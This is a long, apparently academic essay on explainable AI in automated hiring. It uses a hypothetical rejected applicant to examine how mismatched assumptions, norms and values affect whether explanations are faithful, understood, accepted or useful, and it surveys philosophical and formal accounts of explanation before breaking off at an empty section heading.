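# When an explanation of an automated decision succeeds: the role of the receiver's assumptions, norms and expectations

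## What it takes to explain an automated decision to someone

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes entirely or almost entirely, without a human weighing the individual case. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and employers use them to sort job applications. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys of American human-resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The models in these systems are often too complicated for anyone to see directly why a person got a particular result, so researchers in explainable AI develop methods for explaining individual results. A true explanation can still fail, because the person who receives it may have different beliefs about how the system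 works or what an employer should consider, and so draw the wrong conclusion from it or refuse to accept it.

Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, gives the hypothetical example of Nora, a competent job applicant rejected by a company's screening algorithm. Nora asks why, and she wants the true reason, not just a coherent story. The algorithm learned from past data, and what it learned to predict depends on how the company defines a good employee. If staff turnover is expensive, the company may define a good employee as one who stays, and the model then predicts how long each applicant would stay. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, returns to Nora and supposes that the system represents applicants by four facts: age, education level, gender and how long they stayed in their previous job.

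Nora is the receiver, and the explainer is whoever or whatever produces the answer. The explainer could be the company, a recruiter who writes to Nora, or software that computes which facts mattered. It may well be a recruiter rewording the software's output.

Her question is ambiguous. Miller (2017) reports in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most writers on the subject hold that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, called the contrast, even when they leave it unspoken. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the contrast is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the contrast is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

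Nora's question could involve either of two contrasts that *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes. She may be asking why the company rejected her rather than accepting her, where the contrast is an outcome that never happened. Or she may know that Aron, who has a very similar CV, got the job, and be asking why the system rejected her but accepted him, where the contrast is a real event in another case. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose that a master's degree would have raised Nora's score enough for her to be accepted. That explains why she was rejected, but if Aron has no master's degree either, it doesn't explain why the system accepted him.

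### Four kinds of background assumption

A background assumption is anything the explainer or the receiver takes for granted when giving or reading an explanation. A mismatch is a difference between their assumptions that affects how the receiver reads or judges the explanation. Kasirzadeh holds that an explanation succeeds when the assumptions on both sides match, and gives goals and norms as the leading examples. Nora's case involves a wider range of assumptions.

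Some assumptions concern how the system works. Nora may assume that the algorithm scored her competence, when it predicted how long she would stay. If a letter then informed her of a low score, she would think the company found her incompetent. Applicants do fill gaps with assumptions. In *Let's Get You Hired*, Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025) consulted four job seekers while designing a recruitment chatbot. One of them said that a very vague rejection message sometimes made it seem that the company had meant the job for an internal candidate all along.

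Others concern how the world works. The company assumes that someone who left her last job quickly will leave this one quickly, and a recruiter may go further and read the short stay as a lack of diligence. Suppose Nora knows that her last employer closed down. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an employer proposes to reject applicants using a model that predicts whether a new employee will still be there after a year, and managers describe a low score as evidence of poor diligence. The forecast can be accurate even if the inference about character is unfounded. Recruiters also make such mistakes without an algorithm. Bhattacharya and Verbert also heard from a senior staff engineer whom a company had rejected three times for a manager's post. The recruiter wrongly thought the engineer had never managed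 people and, in the engineer's view, did not really know what a staff engineer does.

An explanation can also depend on norms, the standards for what counts as normal. "You stayed only briefly in your last job" presupposes a usual length of stay. If people in Nora's trade change employers every two years and the company's own staff stay for ten, her eighteen months look ordinary to her but alarming to the company. Kasirzadeh notes that norms can have statistical content (what people usually do) or prescriptive content (what they ought to do). An employer who calls eighteen months "brief" may mean that most people stay longer or that a loyal employee would.

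The explainer and receiver may also disagree about what ought to count in a hiring decision, even when they agree on every fact. In the 2021 version of the story, Kasirzadeh imagines a society with strong reason to believe that Nora has used her autonomy to overcome extremely difficult circumstances, and that this matters for hiring, although nobody could derive it from the system's four inputs. Even if an explanation based on those inputs is entirely correct, that society will not accept it as a reason for rejecting her. In the 2019 version, an institution raises the same objection about Nora's dignity.

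These kinds of mismatch overlap, since a norm about loyalty is close to a view about what ought to count. Separating them is useful because they need different remedies. One sentence ("the system predicts how long you would stay") may correct a mismatch about the system, but information about the system cannot settle whether an employer should prefer people who stay.

### What the company might tell her

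Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output. Nora might be told, "The length of your stay in your last job lowered your score the most, and your education raised it slightly." One method, which Kasirzadeh describes, is to change the inputs and trace the effect on the output; another is to approximate the complicated model with a simple one. Many methods calculate the contributions by comparing her case with a reference group, which this explanation leaves out. It also leaves out how much longer she would have had to stay in that job to get a different decision.

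A counterfactual explanation supplies that figure. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The system returned score *p* because some variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; if those values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, it would have returned *p*′. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Nora could be told, "We rejected you because you stayed eighteen months in your last job. Had you stayed three years, we would have invited you to an interview." Ideally the change is as small as possible. Many such explanations are usually true at once, so the explainer has to choose among them. Each describes only the system, so Nora's would be true even if length of stay had no bearing on how well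 people work.

An example-based explanation points to another case: "Aron, whose CV is very similar to yours but who stayed longer in his previous job, got the job." This is easy to follow, but Kasirzadeh warns that the simplicity can suit a company that doesn't want to disclose the main reason for its decision. Aron is presumably a man, so gender may have played a part that the explanation leaves out. The boundaries between types of explanation are loose. Kasirzadeh grouped counterfactuals with examples in 2019 and with causal explanations in 2021.

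All these sentences take the system as given. Kasirzadeh mainly argues in both papers that the system's design is also part of the explanation, because different inputs, training data or targets might have produced a different result. "We count someone who stays as a good employee" also answers Nora's question. It is the most useful of these answers if her complaint is about what the company values.

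### What success can mean

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the system reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can misreport the computations behind an answer. The distinction matters more now that language models write explanations themselves. A model that scores Nora's CV can also write out its reasoning, but *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers studies showing that such text can be convincing and still omit factors that affected the answer. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may measure different aspects of it.

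The receiver has understood an explanation if she can draw correct conclusions about the decision, such as what would have changed it. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a set of abilities that researchers can test. They use the example of April, a rejected applicant. The most basic ability is recognising what an output means, for instance that April came tenth in a ranking. More demanding abilities include assessing whether the ranking was adequate, predicting how the system would rank a given application, and working out what to change in her own. Explaining how the system works is about as demanding as working out what to change, and designing such a system is the most demanding. Speith and colleagues add that an explanation can support these abilities only if it fits what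 the receiver already knows. They would also exclude self-reports as a measure, because people can feel that they understand without having the abilities.

A receiver accepts an explanation when they judge that it gives a good reason for the decision. In Kasirzadeh's example, the system that rejects Nora uses gender as an input, so "because you are a woman" is a true explanation and easy to understand. Nora does not accept it if she knows the legal and ethical values at stake. Accepting an explanation also differs from wanting one. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. Promising a "meaningful explanation" raised the probability that they chose a system by about 13 percentage points, while involving a human in the decision raised it by 27. No participant read an explanation of a decision, so the 13-point figure measures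 how much the offer of one appealed to them.

Lastly, an explanation may let the receiver act. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to give people grounds for contesting a decision and to show them what to change for next time, but Huang and Grote (2026) conclude in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that no single counterfactual will serve both purposes. An applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can look for an internship. If she learns that being three years younger would have done it, she cannot use that as advice, but it may be the evidence of age discrimination she needs. To reapply, she needs an explanation that cites features she can change, whereas to contest the decision as discriminatory she needs one that cites features the employer should not have used, most of which she cannot change. Huang and Grote also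 judge counterfactuals an inefficient way of finding errors in the data. A sentence about Nora's education, for example, would not alert her to a wrong leaving date in the company's files.

An explanation can succeed for Nora in almost any of these ways without succeeding in the others. "Because you are a woman" is faithful and she understands it, but she rejects it as a reason. It is the most useful explanation she could get if she plans to sue, but it does not help her reapply. Suppose the company writes instead that other candidates had more relevant experience. She finds this reasonable and spends a year gaining experience, but the explanation was not faithful, because the model ignores experience. A printout of every weight in the model would be completely faithful, but she would not understand it. The counterfactual about staying three years may be faithful and clear, and she may accept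 it if she sees why turnover worries an employer, but she cannot act on it because she has already left that job.

This independence has limits. If understanding means drawing correct conclusions about the decision, an unfaithful explanation will usually prevent it, however well Nora follows the words. But a simplification can misdescribe a model and still predict its decisions well. For example, "We reject anyone who stayed less than three years" might be false of a model that adds up many small contributions, but still correctly predict the outcome for nearly every applicant like her.

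### Where the evidence comes from

Whether success depends on the receiver depends partly on which of these kinds of success is meant, and different kinds of evidence address different ones. Philosophers argue about what should count as success. Formal modellers start from a definition of success and derive what the explainer and receiver would have to share to achieve it. Analysing an explanation method can establish what the method computes, and hence whether its output is faithful, without involving a receiver. Experimenters can test whether people draw the right conclusions, though some ask only whether people are satisfied. Interviews and field studies involve people with something at stake, but in small numbers or uncontrolled conditions. Legislators and courts decide what explanation an organisation owes a person, which may be less than the person needs to understand the decision.

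Few papers on explainability report studies with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched the literature by keyword and found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported such a study. A keyword search will miss some studies, but hardly enough to make them common.

So some results that seem to conflict are compatible. Participants in one experiment may like an explanation that participants in another cannot use to predict the system's output, since liking and predicting are different things. Two studies that measure the same thing can still produce different results because their receivers differ. Wang and colleagues point out that people react differently to a decision about themselves than observers do, and that participants in the main earlier experiments of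 their type on human and algorithmic decision-makers judged decisions about somebody else.

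## The philosophical case for and against audience-relative success

Philosophers debated whether an explanation's success depends on its audience long before anyone had to explain an algorithm's output, mostly using examples from science. Nearly all of them accept that the audience decides what to ask, but they disagree about whether it also helps determine what counts as an answer. That disagreement affects how much a company has to know about Nora before it can explain her rejection to her.

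### Van Fraassen on why-questions

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of such questions. He identified a why-question with three components:

Q = (P, X, R)

P is the topic, the fact that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of consideration could count as a reason.

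Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a warped conductor in a power station. Someone who asks why it is warped may want to know what events led to the warping. If those are well known, they may want to know the standing conditions that allowed the events to have this effect, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. Or they may want to know what function the warped shape serves in the station. Similarly, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are compatible answers to the question of why blood circulates. Nora's question can also be read in more than one way, even if she makes clear that she means rejected rather than accepted. She may want to know which facts about her lowered the score, or what the company hoped to achieve by scoring people this way.

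A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant, meaning that it stands in the relation R to the topic P and its contrast class X. In van Fraassen's view, the word "because" signals only this relevance. Suppose the milkman's clatter woke him and he got up at seven. The clatter is a reason if someone asks what led up to his getting up, but not if they ask about his motive, in which case he would reply that he had no real reason and got up from force of habit.

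For van Fraassen, explanation also depends on K, the body of theory and information accepted in the context, which varies with the questioner and audience. A why-question arises only if K implies that the topic is true and the alternatives false, and doesn't rule out every possible answer. Answers are then judged against K. A good answer is probable given K, favours the topic over the alternatives, and compares well with other answers. To judge whether an answer favours the topic, people have to set aside their knowledge that the topic is true, because otherwise its probability is 1 whatever the answer. Van Fraassen also left it to the context to determine which part of K remains, and admitted that neither he nor his rivals could say much about how to select it.

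One of his examples of comparing answers is close to Nora's case. A university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to explain why it turned Janet down. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Suppose Janet applied in history. Then her sex makes no further difference to the probability:

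Prob(not admitted | history and woman) = Prob(not admitted | history)

The department "screens off" her sex, and "Janet applied in history" is the more telling answer to that question. It doesn't help someone who asks instead why the departments that women choose admit so few of their applicants.

### Whether anything can explain anything

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation. If any relation can count as relevant, then for any two true statements there is some context in which the first explains the second. Lloyd and Anderson discuss Kitcher and Salmon's main example in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993). Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and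 planets then counts as an answer. Similarly, a job applicant who believes in graphology might take the slope of her signature to explain her rejection.

Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, think this misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On their reading, context determines only which of the factors recognised by accepted science are relevant, so he would refuse the astrological question just as his critics would. They also accept the consequence that people with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not refuse the question.

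According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, this reply is plausible but relies mostly on "what science currently accepts" to distinguish explanations from non-explanations. That standard offers no guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but dispute whether it explains something. Kitcher and Salmon had posed much the same problem as a dilemma. Without constraints, anything can count as an explanation, but with them, van Fraassen has to admit what he wanted to deny, that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observations. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, instead require explanations to give information about causes and let the listener's needs determine which causes to mention.

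For automated decisions, one part of this dispute is easy to settle. The company can find out whether the slope of Nora's signature affected her score by changing that input, running the system again and seeing whether the output changes. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about graphology. But this kind of test can't establish whether a short stay in the last job is a good reason to reject a person. Nora and the company may disagree about what is relevant, and accepted science does not settle which of them is right.

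### Strevens and the facts behind the conversation

Michael Strevens takes the opposite view, in a passage that Potochnik quotes and disputes in *Scientific Explanation*. He writes that a phenomenon is explained by "a set of causal facts", and that the acts of communication we call explanations are attempts to convey some of them. He thinks philosophers of explanation should study communication as astronomers study atmospheric distortion, in order to see the stars more clearly.

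His method for finding the explanatory facts does not mention a listener. As Potochnik describes it in *Explanation and Understanding*, one starts with a description of the causal process that entails the event. One then makes the description as abstract as possible, as long as it still entails the event and the processes it covers remain causally similar at the physical level. Whatever remains in the description made a difference to the event, and a person who grasps it understands the event.

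Strevens does allow explanations that take something as given. Suppose people ask why a man survived, given that he had swallowed poison. The answer is that he took an antidote. The poisoning is neither a cause of his survival nor irrelevant to it. Strevens calls what is taken as given an explanatory framework, and he ranks explanations that need one below those that do not. Almost anything a company could usefully tell Nora would need one. For example, "You stayed only eighteen months in your last job" explains her rejection if we take as given that the company scores applicants by how long they are likely to stay.

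Potochnik thinks Strevens has the ranking wrong, since scientists constantly give explanations of this kind and seldom try to replace them. *Scientific Explanation* takes the argument further with the example of vampire bats. Bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for bats in their group that found none. Two groups of biologists ask why the bats share selectively rather than not at all, so their questions have the same topic and contrast. One group is interested in natural selection and wants to know that bats that share get fed in turn when their own hunts fail. The other is interested in how the trait passes from one generation to the next, perhaps through genes or learning. Neither group's answer explains the sharing to the other group. Potochnik adds that a combined answer would be worse for both, because it would wrongly suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats inherit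 the habit.

A defender of Strevens can say that the two groups are asking different questions in the same words. Potochnik replies that they want the same feature of the bats explained but are interested in different causes. It isn't obvious what could settle this. Van Fraassen tries to support his side with a story about a man who built a tower high enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace at sunset. The height of a tower normally explains the length of its shadow, but here the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower. Critics reply, convincingly, that the man's wish for such a shadow explains the height, and that the wish came before the tower, so the order of cause and effect doesn't depend on who is asking.

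According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any theory of explanation is compatible with an audience's interests determining which fact they want explained and what they want it contrasted with. The controversial claim is that, even once both are specified, whether an answer explains the fact still depends on the audience's interests. Nora's case doesn't depend on this claim. If a company can give a long, truthful answer to a question she didn't ask, then the success of its explanation already depends on what she wanted explained.

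### Kasirzadeh's matching claim

Kasirzadeh borrows from both sides. In the 2019 paper, explanations track true facts, as they do for Strevens, but the audience then matters because people interpret those facts and judge them against their own background assumptions. Kasirzadeh writes that an AI system gives "successful and effective explanations" if all the assumptions required for the decision match the receiver's. As stated, this is a sufficient condition, so an explanation may still succeed despite a mismatch, although in all the examples that follow, a mismatch leads somebody to reject the explanation.

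According to Kasirzadeh, different kinds of explanation rest on different assumptions. If the company explains which measured features represented Nora in the model, it assumes that numbers can capture what matters about an applicant. If it explains that people with her record tend to leave early, it assumes that a pattern in a group can justify a decision about one person. If it compares her with Aron, it assumes that he is a fair comparison. Nora might accept that Aron is a fair comparison and still object to the other two assumptions.

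The 2021 paper turns this into a framework of reasons, values and stakeholders. The reasons are six kinds of explanation. Three concern the system's design, which covers its mathematical objective and way of learning, its choice of features, and its training data. The other three concern the inputs of a particular case, and one cites correlations, one cites causes or counterfactuals, and one cites examples. The values are the judgements behind each kind of explanation, including decisions about how to measure things. Kasirzadeh mentions a study of systems for allocating scarce health care. These systems measured the benefit to a patient by predicting the patient's health-care costs, which caused morally significant harm to Black patients. A patient told only that the system predicted little benefit could not have seen that the problem was in how it measured benefit.

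As in earlier classifications, the stakeholders include people who build, run and examine such systems and people subject to their decisions. Kasirzadeh adds ethicists, social scientists and other critics, whose job would be to question the values. No single explanation could match the assumptions of so many groups, and Kasirzadeh doesn't expect it to. An ethicist may want to challenge a value that the company and Nora both take for granted.

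### Assumptions for reading and assumptions to be changed

The matching claim can apply to only some of the assumptions behind a decision, not literally all of them. If Nora already shared every assumption, including what the system predicts, which inputs it uses and how long a stay the company wants, she could work out for herself why it rejected her and would need no explanation. People need explanations because some of their assumptions are missing or wrong.

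Nora needs certain assumptions to understand the explanation. To follow "You stayed only briefly in your last job", she has to know that "briefly" means briefly by the standard of the company's own staff. If she and the company differ over this, she will misread the letter. She also has to realise that the sentence explains why the company rejected her rather than accepting her, not why Aron did better. The explanation is supposed to change other assumptions, such as her belief that the system scored her competence, so a disagreement over what the system scored is a reason to write the letter.

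One explanation may require the receiver to hold an assumption already, while another supplies it. Nora can read "Your score was low" correctly only if she already knows that the score is a forecast of how long she would stay. She would learn that fact from the explanation "The score is a forecast of how long you would stay".

In van Fraassen's logic of questions, which draws on the work of Nuel Belnap, a correction is an answer that denies something the question presupposes. If Nora asks why the system found her incompetent, the right response is a correction, because the system did not assess her competence. An explainer who deferred to her assumptions and looked for signs of incompetence in her file would be answering a question that doesn't arise.

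Belnap's approach also shows how a true statement can mislead. Suppose someone asks a woman whether she wore the black hat or the white hat yesterday, and she says, "I did not wear the white one." Strictly, she may have worn neither, but her answer is complete for a questioner who assumes she wore one of them. Explainers rely on such assumptions all the time to keep their answers brief. Now suppose Nora is sure that the system looks only at education and experience, and the company tells her, truthfully, that her education counted in her favour. She will conclude that her experience counted against her, even though the system ignores experience.

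A more modest version of the matching claim still holds. For Nora to understand the decision, she and the company must agree on whatever assumptions she will use to draw conclusions from the explanation, or the explanation must correct her. For some of these assumptions, she only needs to know the company's norm, not adopt it. She can read "briefly" by the company's standard while thinking that a company that expects people to stay for ten years is out of touch.

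### When the receiver refuses the reason

Most of Kasirzadeh's cases are about values, where a person can know what an assumption is without sharing it. In one case, a strict deontologist, who judges acts by duties and not by their consequences, receives an explanation of a moral decision that rests on adding up consequences. The deontologist has reason to resist the explanation because of its style of reasoning, but has to understand the reasoning to object on that ground.

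The explanation that Nora is a woman works the same way. Kasirzadeh calls it a bad explanation, but the 2021 paper's diagnosis is that the system wrongly treated gender as relevant, which is a fault in the decision. If the fault were in the explanation, the company could fix it by explaining better. It could give Nora a different reason that she would mind less. Or it could persuade her that women make worse employees, and then her assumptions would match the company's and the explanation would succeed according to the matching claim. Neither would be an improvement. It seems better to say that the explanation succeeded and that the decision it explained was discriminatory.

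Kasirzadeh has a reasonable defence. People who ask for reasons often want a justification, and the paper lists public acceptance, trust and debate about whether to use algorithms at all among the purposes of explainable AI. If the company offers "because you are a woman" as a justification, it fails, and it should fail. Kasirzadeh also writes that such disagreement can reveal a moral or social mismatch between the explanation's producer and its receiver, which makes the receiver's refusal informative. On this reading, the dispute over audience-relative success is mostly about the word "success", and separating understanding from acceptance resolves most of it.

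But Nora is right to refuse the reason because of what law and ethics require, not merely because her assumptions differ from the company's. An applicant who saw nothing wrong with discrimination would wrongly accept the same reason. So a receiver's acceptance is weak evidence that the reason was good, unless we have independent grounds for trusting the receiver's values.

In the autonomy case, by contrast, the objection is that something was left out. The four inputs explain Nora's score, but they do not explain why the system took no account of how she overcame her circumstances. That is a further why-question with its own contrast, and the answer is that somebody designed the system around four features that were easy to measure. The company can improve its explanation by adding that fact, without anyone changing their values, though the society in the example may still think the decision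 wrong. In the 2019 version, an institution believes that dignity cannot be weighed on the same scale as measured features, so extra inputs would not satisfy it either.

Kasirzadeh supports these invented cases with a real one. In 2019 a 96-year-old man named Coella appeared in court in Rhode Island for speeding in a school zone. He explained that he had been driving his son, who had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. Kasirzadeh doubted that a neural network could ever represent such a consideration. That doubt is less convincing now, because a language model can take Coella's statement, or Nora's covering letter, as ordinary text input. It is still an open question whether a system would give this information the right weight, and whether a system should be the one to weigh it.

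Cases like these show that a person can fully understand an explanation and still have good grounds to refuse it. A single consistent example is enough to establish this, but it can't establish how often real applicants refuse explanations on such grounds, or whether people who receive a rejection letter separate "I don't understand this" from "I don't agree with this".

### Simplified models and pleasing falsehoods

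One objection to making success depend on the receiver is that it might let a company tell her whatever she will believe. A letter saying that other candidates had more relevant experience fits Nora's assumptions, but it is false. Van Fraassen and Kasirzadeh both rule it out by requiring explanations to be true. In practice, van Fraassen's requirement gives Nora only limited protection, because people judge answers by what they already accept. They reject an answer if their background beliefs imply that it is false, and otherwise ask how probable those beliefs make it. Nora would therefore rate the false letter highly.

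In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez deliberately drops the requirement that explanations be true. He argues that nobody can meet it for an opaque model, since inspecting all the weights in a neural network does not reveal why it made a particular decision. He concludes that researchers should aim for understanding instead, which many philosophers think can tolerate some falsehood. The moderate position is that only the central claims have to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls the idealised models of science "felicitous falsehoods", which are literally untrue but indispensable to understanding the world. Páez thinks a simple model that approximates a complicated one can work in the same way, giving people indirect access to facts they could not otherwise grasp.

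Páez also thinks the audience matters a great deal. Doctors and parole officers who use opaque systems will not become computer scientists, so explanations have to suit what they know and need. He quotes De Graaf and Malle, who hold that success depends on the audience's "assumptions, knowledge, and interests." Yet he rejects van Fraassen's theory because he thinks it deprives explanation of all objectivity. In effect, he keeps the traditional philosophical account of explanation and puts the audience's role in the theory of understanding.

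Páez's claim that true explanations are out of reach looks too strong. He points to the randomness in how engineers train and evaluate these models, but once training is over, a scoring model will ordinarily give the same output for the same input. The company can replace Nora's eighteen months with three years and run the model again. If the output changes to an interview, then "Had you stayed three years, we would have invited you" is true without idealisation. The company still cannot give her an account of the computation that is both complete and simple enough for her to follow.

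Simplification is still useful, but the harder problem is telling a helpful falsehood from a merely pleasing one. "We reject anyone who stayed less than three years" can be helpful, while the letter about experience is merely pleasing. The difference is in the conclusions Nora draws, which anyone with access to the system can check, however satisfied she feels. This also answers much of the worry about objectivity. Whether a dose of medicine is safe depends on the patient, but not on whether the patient believes it is safe, and an explanation's success can depend on its receiver in the same way.

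A simplification that is safe for one receiver can be harmful to another. The three-year rule leaves out any small penalty the model gives women. Nora may lose little by not knowing about the penalty if it was too small to affect her result. A regulator examining ten thousand applications would be badly misled by the same rule, because a small penalty changes many results at that scale.

### When lay understanding is the only aim

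This is close to Kasirzadeh's warning that a company can hide its main reason behind a simple explanation whenever lay understanding is the only goal. In another example from both papers, a company tells a credit-card applicant that it would have approved the application if the applicant had John's age and salary. This explanation is easy to understand but reveals very little about how the company decides, not even whether age or salary mattered more.

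The warning applies even when the explanation is true and the receiver reads it correctly. Suppose the model penalised Nora both for her short stay and for being a woman, and that either a longer stay or being a man would have got her an interview. The company tells her only about the stay. She correctly concludes that a longer stay would have changed the result, and she accepts the reason. Testing only how Nora read the letter would reveal little wrong. To see the problem, someone has to compare the letter with the facts about what made a difference to the decision, whether or not she asked about them. Strevens's account is most useful here because it supplies the body of facts from which the company selected.

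Kasirzadeh proposes preparing a full explanation of any decision with serious consequences, including the mathematics and design choices that few applicants could follow, and then shortening it for particular receivers. It is easier to shorten a full account than to expand a minimal one. A low-stakes task, such as sorting pictures of cats, would not need such a full explanation.

But Nora cannot read the full account, and a company can hide its main reason in four hundred pages about as effectively as by omitting it from a single page. The remedy works only if someone who can read the long version, perhaps a regulator or one of the critics on Kasirzadeh's list of stakeholders, checks the short version against it. When Nora read her letter, she would then be relying on one more background assumption, that someone had made this check.

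## Formal models of explainer and receiver

Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to formalize claims about matching assumptions by representing the receiver's beliefs mathematically and calculating how an explanation changes them. Such a calculation can show that a true explanation would mislead a sensible reader and which difference in assumptions would cause this, but not that real applicants reason the way the model assumes.

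### Explaining to someone who already knows something

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, Gärdenfors (1980) argued that whether one statement explains another depends on what the receiver already knows, as well as on the statements themselves. He assumed that people ask for explanations of facts that surprised them, and that an explanation makes the fact less surprising.

Van Fraassen had left open what remains of a receiver's beliefs once she sets aside her knowledge of the fact itself. Gärdenfors's answer was that she gives up this one belief and keeps as many of her others as she can. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, a paper first presented in 1997, state his definition as follows. For a person who accepts E, X is an explanation of E if

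Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E) and Pr(X) < 1

Pr stands for the receiver's present probabilities, and Pr⁻ for the probabilities she would have if she did not believe E. The first condition requires X to make E more likely, and the second requires X to be news to her.

In Gärdenfors's example, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A close friend who knows that he worked in asbestos manufacturing for years needs to hear that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer. Someone who knows the risk but not his job needs to hear that he worked with asbestos. Someone who knows neither fact needs both. Nora is in the friend's position. She knows that she stayed eighteen months in her last job, so to understand her rejection she needs to hear that the company scores applicants by how long they are likely to stay. A recruiter who knows the scoring rule but hasn't opened her file needs to hear about the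 eighteen months.

But the definition is too broad. Chajewska and Halpern point out that "E, and this coin landed heads" raises the probability of E to 1, so it counts as the best possible explanation of E for anyone who did not see the coin. The definition also allows a symptom to explain a disease, because having the symptom raises the probability of having the disease. Suppose a friend at the company tells Nora that it has rejected her and that the rejection email is in her spam folder. The email gives Nora a reason to believe the news, but it doesn't explain why the company rejected her.

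*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) kept the receiver's knowledge in the definition but required causation instead of a rise in probability. It represents the world by a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how some of them depend on others. In its main example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest. The causes are disjunctive if either match was enough to burn the forest down, and conjunctive if it took both. Each match is an actual cause of the fire in both cases. In the conjunctive case, the forest would have survived without it. In the disjunctive case, the forest would have burned anyway, but the definition of a cause allows us to suppose that the other arsonist stayed at home, and then the match would have made the difference.

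X then explains E to a receiver if four conditions hold:

1. E is true in every situation the receiver considers possible.
2. X contains an actual cause of E in each of those situations where X is true.
3. No part of X would meet the second condition by itself.
4. The receiver considers it possible that X is true and possible that it is false.

Suppose both matches were needed to start the fire, but the receiver also considers it possible that lightning started it when only the first arsonist was in the forest. "Both arsonists did it" then meets the second condition, but "the first arsonist did it" fails because his match caused nothing in the lightning case.

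An explanation can also partly meet the definition. A holiday in the Canary Islands explains Victoria's tan only if it was sunny there. If the receiver is 90% sure that it was, Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. Halpern later revised the definition so that an explanation need only include part of a cause, and *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses this version. *Contrastive Explanation* extends the original definition to questions about why one thing happened rather than another.

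The fourth condition is a problem for rejection letters because most of the reasons they give are facts that applicants already know about themselves. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard) gives a counterexample to the condition. Bob asks why a house burned down. He knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but he doesn't know whether thatch or drought can cause fires. "Because the roof was thatched" seems a good answer, yet the fourth condition excludes it. The paper concedes that the condition could be defended by treating the causal information Bob picks up from the answer as the real explanation. Halpern and Pearl's more general definition lets an explanation include causal information, but the receiver must still have been unsure of the fact it cites.

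None of these definitions includes an explainer with beliefs of their own, a criticism that *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) makes of Halpern and Pearl. Chajewska and Halpern even assumed, for simplicity, that the user knows exactly what the system knows, which rules out any mismatch between the two. They admitted that this assumption was unrealistic.

### Adding an explainer

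Harding and colleagues add the explainer, using a method from the study of conversation in which a speaker chooses her words by anticipating how the listener will interpret them. The receiver has asked why E happened. He considers several causal situations possible and gives each a prior probability. He must also choose an action, and each action's reward depends on which situation is true.

The first step describes a "literal listener". He takes "E because X" to mean that X was an actual cause of E, rules out every situation *s* in which that is false, and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged:

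P₀(*s* | message) ∝ Prior(*s*) if the message is true in *s*, and 0 otherwise

He then chooses an action *a*, usually but not always the one that now looks best:

π₀(*a* | message) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of *a*)

Here β is a rationality parameter. When β is 0, he chooses at random, and as β increases, he more reliably picks the action with the highest expected reward.

The second step describes the explainer, who knows the true situation. For each message she might send, she works out the average reward U that the literal listener would get in that situation. She subtracts the cost of the message, since long or obscure messages take effort to produce and understand, and tends to choose the message with the highest result:

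P(message | *s*) ∝ exp(β′ × [U − cost])

The third step describes a "pragmatic listener", who considers why she chose this message. He weights each situation by how likely she would have been to send it there:

P(*s* | message) ∝ Prior(*s*) × P(message | *s*)

The goodness of an explanation for a given receiver is the average reward they get in the true situation after hearing it, minus the average reward they would have got without it. An explanation that pleases the receiver but leads them to act worse has negative goodness.

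### When a true explanation is worse than none

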